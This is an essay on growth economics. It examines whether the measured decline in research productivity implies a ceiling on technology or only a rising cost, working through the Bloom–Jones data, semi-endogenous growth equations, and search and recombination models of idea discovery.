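# Do harder-to-find ideas imply a ceiling on capability, or only a rising cost?

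## How research productivity is measured and how far it has fallen

Research productivity is the amount of technological progress that a given amount of research produces. Economists have measured it in many fields, and in most of them it has fallen for decades, so each advance takes more scientists and more money than the last. Some people conclude only that progress now costs more, while others conclude that science is nearing a limit and that an artificial intelligence (AI) doing science would soon reach it too.

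Computer chips are the standard example. From the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for more than four decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. But Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the number of researchers needed for each doubling grew more than 18-fold over that time. Whether this points to a limit or only to a rising cost depends a good deal on what the four economists did and did not measure.

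### Technology level, research effort and the ratio between them

For a single technology, the technology level, A, can be a simple measure such as transistors per chip or bushels of corn per acre. For a whole economy, economists use total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not account for. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it by dividing an index of real output by an index of combined labour and capital inputs. In the Bureau's preliminary estimates for 2025, private business sector output grew by 2.6%, combined inputs grew by 1.7%, and total factor productivity rose by 0.8% (the figures don't match exactly because of rounding).

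Economists attribute such gains partly to better technology, but other factors matter too. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the evidence for the OECD, cites work by the economist Dietrich Vollrath that traces part of the US slowdown since 2000 to consumers spending more on services and workers moving around the country less. Neither has much to do with invention. Growth also varies a good deal from year to year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025) puts growth for 2024 at 1.5%, nearly twice the figure for the following year. Bloom and colleagues smooth out such swings by averaging over whole decades.

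Research effort, S, is the quantity of research input. A headcount of scientists would miss the equipment and materials that laboratories buy, so Bloom and colleagues usually divide total spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of a skilled worker. The result, which they call the "effective number of researchers", is the number of people the budget could employ if all of it went on salaries. In Clancy's example, an industry spends $20 million on R&D in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000, all adjusted for inflation. Spending quadruples, but research effort stays the same because each budget could hire 1,000 scientists. If half the money goes on equipment, the industry employs 500 people in both years, but S is still 1,000.

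Dividing by wages makes the eventual result more striking, because it removes the growth in research budgets that comes from scientists being paid more. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in the working-paper version of the same article, divided national investment in "intellectual property products" by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Most of this investment is R&D, but it also includes software, books, music and films.

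Research productivity is then the growth rate of A divided by S, which gives the accounting identity

*growth rate of A = research productivity × S.*

If 1,000 effective researchers raise A by 2% a year, and a generation later it takes 2,000 to get the same 2%, research productivity has halved. The identity is true by definition, but we can use data to test whether research productivity stays constant over time, as a large family of growth models assumes. In those models, a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing by a fixed percentage forever, and a subsidy that permanently adds researchers permanently raises the growth rate.

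### The measured declines

The assumption does badly in every setting that the four economists tried.

| Case | Technology measure | Measure of effort (S) | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | total factor productivity | spending on intellectual property products ÷ skilled wage | 5.1% a year; 41-fold since the 1930s |
| Computer chips | transistors per chip | semiconductor R&D ÷ skilled wage | 6.8% a year; more than 18-fold since the early 1970s |
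| Corn, soybeans, cotton, wheat | crop yield | agricultural R&D ÷ skilled wage | about 5% a year |
| Cancer, heart disease | years of life saved | scientific articles or clinical trials | similar to the crops |
| US companies | sales, staff, sales per employee, market value | company R&D ÷ skilled wage | falls on average, with wide variation |

Research productivity in the US economy, measured as growth in total factor productivity divided by research effort, fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Research effort rose 23-fold over that period, an average of 4.3% a year, while growth in total factor productivity fell by a factor of a little under two. Most of the fall in research productivity therefore comes from the rise in effort. Van Reenen (2017) writes in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a short brief on the joint work, that research productivity halves about every 13 years,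 so the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

Research productivity fell unevenly. In the 2017 working paper's figures by decade, it dropped by a factor of 8 between the 1960s and the 2000s, but by a factor of only 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s. It rose slightly from the 1980s to the 1990s because productivity growth increased proportionally more than research effort.

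The arithmetic is simpler for chips because the growth rate hardly changed. Chip density doubled every two years for nearly half a century, which is continuously compounded growth of about 35% a year. The decline in research productivity therefore comes entirely from the rise in research effort. Productivity fell 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years. Forty years of doubling at that rate multiplies chip density about a million times, so the 18-fold rise in annual research effort, though large, is far smaller than the gain in density.

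Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity fell so fast in chips precisely because the industry expanded its research so fast. If each improvement makes the next one harder, a field that pours in effort will get to the hard improvements sooner. On that view 6.8% a year is not a rate at which ideas decay with the calendar, and a field that did less research would have seen a slower fall. (Semi-endogenous growth models, in which difficulty rises with the technology level, build on this link.)

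Research productivity is measured for both single technologies and the whole economy because each measure could mislead if taken alone. Every product line may run into diminishing returns while inventors keep growth going by starting new lines, such as steam, then electricity, then the combustion engine, then the semiconductor. Guzey and Rischel, whose criticism Clancy reports, similarly argue that technological progress consists mostly of new categories, as when people built cars instead of breeding faster horses. Studies of chips or corn could never rule this out. Figures for the whole economy test it directly, since total factor productivity should include the gains from new lines as well as old ones, and research productivity has fallen steeply by that measure too. The medical figures also help, because years of life saved include the benefits of antibiotics, chemotherapy and every later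 kind of treatment, and saving a year of life still takes more research than it used to.

The economy-wide figure for research productivity may be misleading. As an economy grows, it makes more kinds of products, and its researchers spread out over them. Research productivity could then stay constant within each product line while the total number of researchers rose sharply. Several economists made this argument in the late 1990s to defend the older growth models. Bloom and colleagues therefore went on to study individual technologies, where they also found a decline.

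These answers aren't conclusive. The four economists picked cases with good data, and they acknowledge that such cases may not be representative. They added the company data partly for that reason, but a company's sales can also rise because it enters a bigger market with its existing technology. Chip density is a partial measure too. Henry Kressel, another contributor to the OECD volume, accepts that density has become harder to double but points out that chips have kept improving in energy efficiency and other respects. Still, the finding that research productivity is falling has held up well. Clancy cites a study that found the same pattern among companies in Germany and China, and another that found a general decline across several countries and industries from 1996 to 2015, with some exceptions. He describes considerable agreement about the data. The disagreement is mainly over what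 to call the result and what causes it. *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (Alston and Pardey, 2022), for instance, questions whether a decline in researchers' productivity is responsible for the slowdown in productivity growth.

### What counts as an idea

Ideas have no obvious unit, so Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a proportional improvement. A constant flow of ideas therefore makes productivity (A) grow by a constant percentage. Under this definition, an idea that raises a crop yield from 100 to 101 bushels is the same size as one that raises it from 200 to 202. They acknowledge that the definition is a convenience, and say that a more accurate title for their article might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

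The choice can decide the answer. Clancy gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008 US agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 bushels to about 150. As a percentage, growth slowed from 1.5% a year to 1.0%. Constant effort bought a shrinking proportional gain, so by the definition above research productivity fell by a third. But the same effort also bought the same number of extra bushels every year, and someone who counts bushels would say that improving corn had not become any harder. (Clancy simplifies the figures; the published calculation for corn is more involved.)

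One objection, made in a note on the working paper in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, is that progress is harder on this specification, but it is unclear why this specification should be the benchmark. Growth economists use it because they want to explain why incomes rise by a similar percentage year after year, and in their models that takes a constant percentage growth in technology. Proportional improvement is therefore the right unit for measuring what it costs to sustain 2% growth. It is a less natural unit for asking whether scientists are running out of things to discover. The corn record is close to useless for that question, since the same numbers describe a decline or a steady advance depending on the unit chosen.

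### Two conclusions from the same numbers

Bloom and colleagues calculated these ratios from past growth in A and past research effort. They did not estimate a maximum, such as the best chip that physics allows or the highest yield a corn plant could reach, and their ratio does not require one to exist.

Some people have nevertheless concluded that ideas are running out. When the working paper appeared, The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported the 6.8% annual decline in chip research productivity and added: "In other words, we're running out of ideas." The year before, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *Great Ideas Are Getting Harder to Find* recalls, a Wall Street Journal headline had announced that the economy was out of big ideas. In a VoxEU column, the four economists describe the picture behind such statements, in which discoveries are like oil in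 the ground, a fixed amount that people can pump until none is left. They put the economic historian Robert Gordon among the pessimists, who think that most of the oil of productivity growth is already gone, and Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee among the optimists, who think that plenty remains. To infer a ceiling from the falling ratio, one must also assume that the supply of ideas is fixed and estimate how much is left, and the ratio provides no basis for either.

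The economists' own conclusion is about cost. They keep the comparison with oil but draw the opposite lesson from it. Geologists forecast "peak oil" for decades, but drillers then found deep-sea fields and shale, and the oil kept coming, though each new source cost more to reach. They argue that the number of ideas left to discover matters less than people suppose, and that it also matters how much those ideas cost to find and how much society is prepared to pay. They therefore forecast that growth in advanced countries will keep slowing unless research effort keeps rising. They allow that researchers may have been working through an unusually hard period that will soon give way to decades of easier discoveries. Some people hope AI will bring this about, but the economists think history gives little support to that hope.

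Van Reenen goes further and writes that new concepts are "definitely not depleted". Innovations were still arriving in 2017, so this is fair as a remark about that year. But as a claim about how many concepts remain, it has no more support in the data than the newspaper's claim that they are running out.

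## Why rising cost, slower progress and a ceiling are three different claims

People who say that ideas are getting harder to find may mean any of three things. Rising cost means that each doubling of the technology level, A, takes more research effort, S, than the one before. Slower progress means that A grows by a smaller percentage each year than it used to. A ceiling means that A can never pass some finite level, however much more effort goes into research.

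Rising cost does not imply slower progress or a ceiling. Chip density kept doubling on schedule even as each doubling took more researchers. Progress can also slow because a field loses researchers, even if ideas get no harder to find. A ceiling eventually stops progress, but costs need not rise beforehand. An engineer might raise a motor's efficiency by 1% every year for the same money and still have to stop at 100%, because a motor cannot put out more energy than it takes in.

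Whether there is a ceiling can depend on how one measures A. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that improve AI, uses reliability as an example. The share of tasks that a system gets right cannot pass 100%, but the average time between its mistakes has no maximum. A system that goes from one mistake in ten tasks to one in a thousand gains 9.9 percentage points on the first measure and improves a hundredfold on the second. Anyone who claims that a technology has a ceiling therefore needs to specify the measure.

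A limit on speed is different from both a rising cost and a ceiling. Ord points out that A eventually grows linearly if it can rise by at most a fixed amount each year, and exponentially if it can rise by at most a fixed percentage. Neither path has an upper limit. He thinks AI research probably has a speed limit because each round of improvement takes some minimum time, and he treats an upper limit on the level of A as a separate matter.

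### Shrinking steps can add up to any total

Progress can continue without limit even if every step forward is smaller than the last, as two simple sums show.

Suppose a technology gains 1 unit in its first decade, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. The gains shrink towards zero, but the total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, eventually passes any number, because the terms after 1/2 can be split into endlessly many groups that each add up to more than 1/2. The first group is 1/3 and 1/4. The second is the four terms from 1/5 to 1/8, which are each at least 1/8. Each later group has twice as many terms as the one before. The total grows slowly, though, and takes 12,367 decades to pass 10.

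Now suppose the gains from successive decades of research are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. After ten decades the total is 1.55, and it never reaches 1.65. All later decades combined, however many there are, add less than 0.1.

Both technologies have shrinking gains, but the gains shrink at different rates, and a small difference in rate can decide whether the total has a limit. If the gain at step n is 1/n, the total grows without limit. If it is 1/n^1.01, the total stays below 101, although even the thousandth gain is only about 7% smaller than in the unlimited series. Someone with a few dozen noisy observations would have little hope of telling the two apart.

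### Jones's equation

To work out what rising difficulty does to progress, economists use an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of progress from research effort and the technology level already reached. Romer (1990) used a simple one, which became the basis of many growth models:

dA/dt = δ · S · A

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, δ is a constant for how productive researchers are, and Romer's S is the amount of skilled labour in research. The equation assumes constant research productivity, so steady effort gives steady percentage growth, and doubling S doubles the growth rate.

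The economist Charles Jones, who later became one of the four authors of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, thought this couldn't be right. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial countries contradicts the link between the scale of research and the rate of growth. They had far more researchers than before and were not growing correspondingly faster. He modified Romer's model to fit, and the result is the original semi-endogenous growth model. Its central equation is

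dA/dt = δ · S^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ on research effort accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers working at the same time make progress twice as fast. If λ is 3/4, they make progress only about 1.7 times as fast, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way.

The difficulty exponent β combines two opposite effects. Past discoveries help researchers make new ones, but they also use up the easiest ones. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, calls these effects "standing on shoulders" and "fishing out". When β is 0, past discoveries help so much that the equation becomes Romer's. When β is between 0 and 1, a researcher still adds more to A than a predecessor did, but the percentage gain shrinks. When β is 1, the two effects cancel, so constant effort adds a constant amount to A, as in the simplified corn record. When β is above 1, the absolute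 gains shrink too.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · S^λ / A^β

With λ = 1, research productivity is δ/A^β, which falls as A rises if β is positive. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022), a later review article, gives the values of β that Bloom and colleagues obtained by assuming λ = 1. They range from about 0.2 for computer chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, and the value for the US economy as a whole is about 3.

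The equation has an exact solution. Collecting the A terms on one side and adding up from the starting level, A₀, gives

A^β = A₀^β + βδ ∫ S^λ dt

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives the same formula for a model of AI research. The integral is the total research effort since the start, minus a deduction for duplication, so A^β increases linearly with this total. If researchers can keep adding to the total without limit, A has no limit either, whatever the value of β.

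### The price of a doubling

An example with β = 3 and λ = 1 makes this easier to see. Let A start at 1, and choose the unit of effort so that βδ is also 1. The formula becomes

A³ = 1 + total effort

Doubling A from 1 to 2 raises A³ from 1 to 8, which takes 7 units of effort. Doubling it again to 4 raises A³ to 64, which takes another 56 units, and the next doubling takes 448. Each doubling takes eight times as much effort as the last, because 2³ = 8, so the tenth takes about 940 million units.

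In this model, research productivity falls to an eighth of its previous value each time A doubles, so it tends towards zero as A grows. A ceiling would be a level of A that no finite amount of research could exceed. The model has no such level, because each doubling of A takes a finite amount of research.

How quickly the required research effort grows depends heavily on β. For chips, β is 0.2, so each doubling takes only 15% more effort than the last. Twenty doublings at that rate multiply the effort by 16, close to the 18-fold increase that Bloom and colleagues measured. For corn and soybeans, β is so high that each doubling of yields takes 64 to 128 times as much effort as the one before. Most people would call that a practical end to progress, well before yields reached any biological limit.

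If λ is less than 1, a faster doubling also takes more total research effort. With λ = 3/4, a hundred people working for one year make as much progress as one person working for about 32 years, rather than the 100 years they would match without duplication.

### Three paths for research effort

The amount of effort a doubling requires doesn't determine how long it takes. That also depends on how much effort researchers supply each year. Suppose in the example above they start by supplying 0.03 units a year, which makes A grow at 1%. What happens next depends on whether yearly effort grows, stays constant or shrinks.

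| Research effort | Growth of A after 100 years | A reaches 2 | A reaches 4 | A reaches 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows 3% a year | 1% a year | after 69 years | after 139 years | after 208 years |
| stays constant | 0.25% a year | after 233 years | after 2,100 years | after about 17,000 years |
| shrinks 1% a year | 0.13% a year | never | never | never |

All three rows have the same β, so a given rise in A makes ideas harder to find by the same proportion in each. In the top row, effort rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, so progress does not slow. If effort grows at a rate n, the growth rate of A settles at λn/β, because growth is steady only when S^λ and A^β rise at the same pace. In the example, this rate is 3% divided by 3, or 1%. The same relation gives a rough estimate of β for chip research, where effort grew by 6.8% a year and density by about 35%. With λ =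 1, β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2.

A one-off increase in research, such as a permanent rise in the share of people who do it, speeds up growth only temporarily, though the boost can last a long time if β is small. Jones calculates that growth takes 14 years to fall halfway from 2% a year back to a long-run rate of 1% if β = 3, and 203 years if β = 0.2. With β = 0.2, the boost would look much like a permanent one over any period for which economists have data.

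When effort stays constant, growth slows but never stops. The growth rate after t years is g₀/(1 + βg₀t), where g₀ is the starting rate. When t is large, this is about 1/(βt), so the yearly percentage gains shrink like the terms of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, divided by β. The sum of that series eventually exceeds any number, so A eventually exceeds any level. A larger β makes A grow more slowly, but no value of β limits how high A can go.

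In the bottom row, progress stops. Effort starts at 0.03 units a year and shrinks by 1% a year, so it adds up to 3 units over all future time. The first doubling of A takes 7 units of effort, as it does in the other two rows, so A never doubles. It levels off at the cube root of 4, or about 1.59.

### When researchers run out and ideas do not

The shrinking case could become real. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, asks what happens to growth if the population falls. Women must have slightly more than two children each, on average, to keep a population constant. In the 2019 United Nations figures he uses, the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. Ideas spread between countries, so living standards depend on the total population of all the countries that produce ideas, which he thinks may also eventually decline.

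To keep the model simple, Jones lets everyone produce goods and discover ideas at the same time, so research effort shrinks at the same rate as the population. If this rate is η, the technology level approaches

A₀ · (1 + βg₀/(λη))^(1/β)

If β = 3, λ = 1, and g₀ and η are both 1% a year, income per person ends up about 60% above today's level. With β = 2 and λ = 3/4, which fits the data of Bloom and colleagues about as well, it ends up about 90% above. In what he calls the Empty Planet result, living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

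Income also levels off in a Romer-style model where ideas never get harder to find (β = 0). With the same rates, it levels off at about 2.7 times today's income. Progress stops because the total amount of research people will ever do is finite. Rising difficulty only lowers the level at which it stops.

This kind of limit depends on the supply of researchers. If the population in the β = 3 example shrank by 0.1% a year instead of 1%, technology would level off at more than three times its starting level instead of 1.59 times. If the population stopped shrinking at any point, progress would resume and have no limit. A ceiling in the ideas themselves would hold however many researchers there were and however long they worked.

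A small population is not enough to produce the limit. Jones notes that in his model a constant population of any size keeps finding ideas, so living standards rise "without bound", though ever more slowly. Even a falling population might not produce the limit if it fell gradually enough. If effort declined in proportion to 1/t and λ were 1, total effort would add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so A would have no maximum. Under exponential decline, such as a constant fall of 1% a year, total effort is finite.

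These results assume that people never lose knowledge. Jones mentions the economist Michael Kremer, who noted that technology in Tasmania declined over thousands of years. If a society loses a fixed percentage of its knowledge each year and its number of researchers stays constant, progress will stop when new discoveries only make up for the losses. This limit, too, depends on resources. With β = 3 and λ = 1, eight times as many researchers could sustain twice the level of knowledge. Kremer thought that such losses probably mattered little for the world as a whole.

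Finite resources can also end steady exponential growth without ending progress. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950. In his review article, Jones estimates that population growth, which gave the world more researchers, contributed only about 0.3 percentage points of this, and that over 80% came from other changes. These were chiefly more schooling, a higher share of people in work, a higher share of workers in research, and less discrimination against women and Black Americans, which let more people do the work they were best at. Jones calls the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and the split between population growth and the rising share of researchers depends on how strongly he assumes ideas respond to research.

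None of these other changes can continue forever. The share of people who do research cannot pass 100%, and years of schooling cannot exceed a lifetime. Each change raises the level of income permanently but raises its growth rate only while the change is under way. Once the changes end, growth in income per person in the model falls to about a third of the growth rate of the labour force, so 1% labour force growth would give about 0.3% income growth. (Jones's main exception is machines that could take over the research.) This would be a drastic slowdown, but it follows from limits on people and their time, and A would still have no maximum.

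### Does the missing ceiling come from the evidence or from the equation?

The main objection to drawing comfort from the model is that the absence of a ceiling is built into it. The factor 1/A^β shrinks as A rises but never reaches zero, so a unit of research always produces some improvement. The equation also has the same form at every level of technology. With β = 3, each doubling takes eight times as much research as the previous one, whether A is going from 1 to 2 or from one million to two million. A ceiling would be a particular level at which progress became impossible, and the equation has no term for one.

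Ord writes that diminishing returns alone can't stop A from growing in models of this type, but that this is "just a byproduct of their simple power-law model". (A power law is an equation like Jones's, where one quantity depends on another raised to a fixed exponent.) Slightly different equations easily produce a ceiling. His example starts with exponential growth, dA/dt = kA, and subtracts kA²/K. The subtracted term makes almost no difference while A is far below K, but as A approaches K, the two terms cancel and progress stops.

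Multiplying the right-hand side of Jones's equation by (1 − A/K) likewise puts a ceiling, K, on the technology level, A. If K is 1,000 times today's level, the new factor lowers research productivity by only 0.1% today, and by less than 1% after A has doubled three more times. But the effort needed for each unit of further progress now goes to infinity as A approaches K, and no finite amount of effort takes technology past K. The original equation has no such limit, yet it gives almost the same research productivity today.

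The economists who built these models knew they were making an assumption. Romer wrote that unbounded growth in his own version was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He added that whether research opportunities are petering out is an empirical question that this kind of theory cannot resolve. Jones uses a power function in *Growth and Ideas* to keep the model simple. In the same passage, he illustrates fishing out with a pond that holds only 100 fish, each harder to catch than the last. The illustration doesn't quite fit the equation, in which there is always another fish to catch.

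Ord's objection seems correct, so the semi-endogenous model shouldn't be cited as evidence that science has no ceiling. But it is still good evidence for the weaker claim that falling research productivity doesn't imply a ceiling. A single consistent case in which productivity falls forever and A has no maximum is enough to refute that implication, even if the real world turns out to be different.

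The objection also doesn't affect the argument that harder ideas need not bring stagnation, because that argument is about speed. Progress depends on how hard ideas are to find and how much effort goes into finding them, and over the very long run effort has more than kept up. Kremer found, as Ord reports, that the growth rates of both population and the economy have increased substantially over the last million years. The early figures are rough reconstructions, but the overall increase is too large to be explained by errors in them. If only difficulty mattered, progress should have been fastest in prehistory, when all the easy ideas were still available. Rising difficulty by itself is therefore a poor explanation for the recent slowdown. A good explanation would also have to include why effort, or people's ability to use it, stopped keeping up.

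The long record doesn't show that effort will keep up, and it can't rule out a ceiling far above anything people have reached. Jones has a reason, separate from his equation, to think that ideas won't run out. Ideas are ways of arranging things, and the number of possible arrangements is enormous. Twenty steps in assembling a computer chip can be ordered in more than two billion billion ways, and someone who had tried one every second since the universe began would have got through less than a fifth of them. But Jones also repeats a question that the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked about a similar calculation: "Yes, but how many of them are like chicken ice cream?" We can't tell from the number of arrangements how many would be improvements, or how good the best one is.

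## When the supply of better ideas has an upper bound

Some growth models treat research as a search and model the quality of undiscovered ideas directly. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997), researchers draw production techniques of varying quality at random from a probability distribution. Producers use only the best technique found so far. Nobody forgets a technique, so the best never gets worse, but most new draws fall short of it and change nothing.

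In such a model the technology level, A, is the quality of the best draw, and each draw takes one unit of research effort. A ceiling is an upper bound on the distribution of quality. We can compare how the model behaves with and without one.

### The chance of a new best

Suppose researchers have drawn N techniques independently from the same distribution, and no two are equally good. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one is the best so far is 1/N. The first technique is always a new best. The second has a 1/2 chance of being one, the tenth 1/10 and the thousandth 1/1,000.

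The argument uses only the ranking of the draws, not their size. Kortum derived the result in an earlier working paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), in which inventors get a patent whenever they beat the previous best. The result holds there for any continuous distribution, and Jones (2022) points out in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that this includes distributions with an upper bound. Between the tenth draw and the thousandth, the chance of success per attempt falls a hundredfold. The fall is the same whether the upper bound is just above the current best or doesn't exist, so a falling success rate is not evidence of a ceiling.

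A long run of failures isn't good evidence either. The 1/N figure is an average, and the next draw has a smaller chance if the current best is unusually good. Jones proves that, after many draws, these chances vary around 1/N in the same way for every continuous distribution. By his formula, about one field in ten has a current best so good that the next draw has less than a tenth of the average chance of beating it. Researchers in such a field could easily believe they were running out of ideas when an earlier colleague had been lucky.

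The average number of new bests in N draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, the sum from the previous section. A thousand draws produce about 7.5 new bests, and a million produce about 14.4. To keep finding them at a steady rate, researchers have to raise the total number of draws by a constant percentage every year.

Kortum wanted to explain why employing more researchers had not led to more patents. The United States granted its own inventors about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, even though industry employed far more scientists and engineers at the end of that period than a few decades earlier. In his model, discoveries become less and less likely, but companies keep paying for research because a larger economy makes each patent worth more.

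### How much each new best adds

The difference between a world with a ceiling and one without is in the size of the improvements. Compare three distributions:

- **Bounded.** Quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 (a uniform distribution).
- **Thin-tailed.** Quality has no maximum, but very high values are extremely rare. In an exponential distribution with mean 1, about one draw in 20 exceeds 3 and one in 22,000 exceeds 10.
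- **Fat-tailed.** Quality has no maximum, and very high values are less rare. In a Pareto distribution with exponent 3, starting at 1, the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, so one draw in 27 exceeds 3 and one in 1,000 exceeds 10.

| Distribution | Best of 10 draws | Best of 1,000 draws | Average effect of a new best | Fall in research productivity, draw 10 to draw 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 0.91 | 0.999 | closes half the remaining gap to 1 | 10,000-fold |
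| Thin-tailed | 2.9 | 7.5 | adds 1 | about 260-fold |
| Fat-tailed | 2.2 | 10 | multiplies A by 1.5 | 100-fold |

The figures for the best draw are averages in the bounded and thin-tailed cases. In the fat-tailed case, they are the level that one draw in N exceeds, because a few enormous draws would pull the average well above the usual result (to 13.5 for 1,000 draws). Research productivity, here the expected percentage gain in A from one more draw, falls at least 100-fold in every row because new bests become 100 times rarer. In the bounded case, improvements also become 100 times smaller relative to A, so productivity falls 10,000-fold.

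If researchers double the total number of draws every decade, they halve the remaining gap each decade in the bounded case, so progress slows toward zero even though effort grows exponentially. With the thin tail, they add about 0.7 to A each decade, so A keeps growing but by a shrinking percentage. With the fat tail, they raise A by about 26% each decade for as long as the doubling continues.

So of the three, only the fat tail turns exponentially growing search into steady exponential progress. Kortum proves that this steady progress requires the Pareto shape in his model. New best ideas arrive at a constant rate, so each must improve on the last by the same percentage on average, however high A already is, and only the Pareto distribution has this property.

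The fat-tailed case also reproduces the previous section's power-law growth equation, with λ = 1 and the Pareto exponent as β, so with an exponent of 3 each doubling of A again takes eight times as much effort as the last. Doubling A takes far more effort with the thin tail. Raising the average best from 7.5 to 15 takes about 1.8 million draws in total instead of 1,000, and doubling it again takes nearly 6 trillion. In the bounded case, no amount of effort can double A once it is above 0.5.

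The uniform distribution makes a ceiling look closer than it has to be, because it puts a tenth of all techniques in the top tenth of the range. Suppose instead that only one technique in ten billion is that good, and that techniques thin out smoothly towards the top. The best technique found would then typically score 0.21 after 10 draws, 0.50 after 1,000 and 0.75 after a million. Researchers who had made a thousand draws would still have half the range ahead of them, and would need to multiply their total effort by a thousand to cover half of what remained. The ceiling would still exist, but the rising effort needed for further progress would hold researchers back long before they got near it.

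### When ideas are combinations of other ideas

Jones is uneasy about having to assume that ideas follow a Pareto distribution. Economists find Pareto distributions in city sizes and incomes, but they usually explain those by some process of growth. His alternative relies on the fact that new ideas are often combinations of old ones. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press.

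Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a growth model on this fact. He compared research to an agricultural station that cross-pollinates existing plants to develop new ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay that discusses his idea, gives an example. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs produce a useful new idea, the total rises to about 149 ideas, which form 11,026 pairs. Researchers have already tried 4,950 of these, and 1% of the other 6,076 gives 61 more ideas, for a total of 210.

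Repeating the step produces 319 ideas, then 607, then 1,939, then nearly 19,000. The early rounds look like ordinary exponential growth, with gains of 40% to 50% each, but later rounds grow much faster. To get from 1,939 ideas to 19,000, though, researchers must test about 1.7 million pairs in one round. If they can run only 10,000 tests a round, they will find 100 useful ideas a round, however many pairs remain untested. Weitzman's main conclusion is that growth is ultimately limited less by people's ability to generate new ideas than by their ability to process potential ideas into something usable.

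Jones combines this with Kortum's search. He treats an idea as a recipe that either includes or leaves out each available ingredient. Each added ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, so 3 ingredients make 8 recipes, counting the empty one, 10 make 1,024 and 20 make more than a million. If recipe quality has the thin-tailed distribution in the table, the quality of the best recipe averages 7.5 with 10 ingredients, 14.4 with 20 and 28.3 with 40.

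Doubling the ingredients therefore roughly doubles A. If researchers work through 2% more ingredients each year, A also ends up growing by 2% a year. This doesn't require a fat tail, because the number of recipes grows fast enough to make up for the rarity of very good ones.

Many common distributions give steady growth, including the normal distribution (the bell curve), with which A grows half as fast as the number of ingredients. Jones shows that somewhat fatter tails make growth accelerate without limit, while tails thinner still than the normal distribution's let A rise by only a constant amount each year. He also requires a distribution with no upper bound. If quality were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best of the million recipes from 20 ingredients would already be within about a millionth of the maximum. When quality is bounded, rapid growth in the number of possible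 recipes only gets researchers to the ceiling sooner.

Patent counts have risen steeply since the 1980s. Jones takes this as support for his thin-tailed model over Kortum's fat-tailed one, but neither model has a ceiling.

A more serious difficulty is how much testing Jones's model assumes. When researchers add a 41st ingredient, they learn the quality of about a trillion new recipes. Jones replies that people can quickly rule out bad recipes such as chicken ice cream, and that chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining every line. He adds that few of the new recipes deserve much time. Each new ingredient yields, on average, about 0.7 recipes that beat every recipe tested before them, whether it adds a thousand recipes or a trillion.

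These are good reasons to think that researchers can skip most combinations, but they don't show that researchers can keep doing so as the number of combinations keeps doubling. Weitzman's limit on processing would still apply if each researcher could judge only a fixed number of recipes a year. The total number judged would then grow only as fast as cumulative research effort, and the thin tail would again yield a constant absolute gain and a shrinking percentage gain.

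### A finite list of combinations

A fixed list of ingredients makes a finite number of recipes, so the quality of the best one is, in principle, a ceiling. But 300 ingredients make about 2 × 10⁹⁰ recipes, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰. With the thin-tailed distribution, the best of these recipes would have a quality of about 208. Someone who had tested a billion recipes every second since the universe began would have reached about 62, less than a third of that.

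This ceiling hardly matters to anyone testing recipes at random. It matters even less if discoveries become new ingredients, as Jones supposes, because the list of ingredients then keeps growing. A limit on quality matters much more. If quality were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, there would be almost nothing left to gain after the first thousand recipes, even with the same 300 ingredients. The best possible technology could therefore be only slightly better than the current one, even when the number of possible combinations is enormous.

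### Researchers who know where to look

The 1/N result depends on independent draws from an unchanging distribution, but real researchers build on past discoveries and choose what to work on. In Kortum's model, researchers cannot choose which product to improve, and past discoveries do not improve future draws. He says he left out such spillovers to keep the model simple. He also argues in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* that the model could not fit his data if spillovers were very strong, because they would have prevented the observed fall in patents per researcher.

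Recipes that share most of their ingredients will often be about equally good, so the number of recipes is a poor guide to the amount of search. If a million recipes came in a thousand families of near-copies, testing them all would be little better than making a thousand independent draws. Jones leaves this similarity for later work, though he expects his result to survive if it fades quickly as recipes become more different.

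Yet similarity between recipes also lets researchers learn, because a recipe close to a good one is worth trying. Draw N can then have a better than 1/N chance of being the best so far. Jones compares new bests to record temperatures. In a steady climate, the chance that day N is the hottest so far is 1/N, but in a warming climate records come more often. Researchers who learn where to look likewise draw from an improving distribution.

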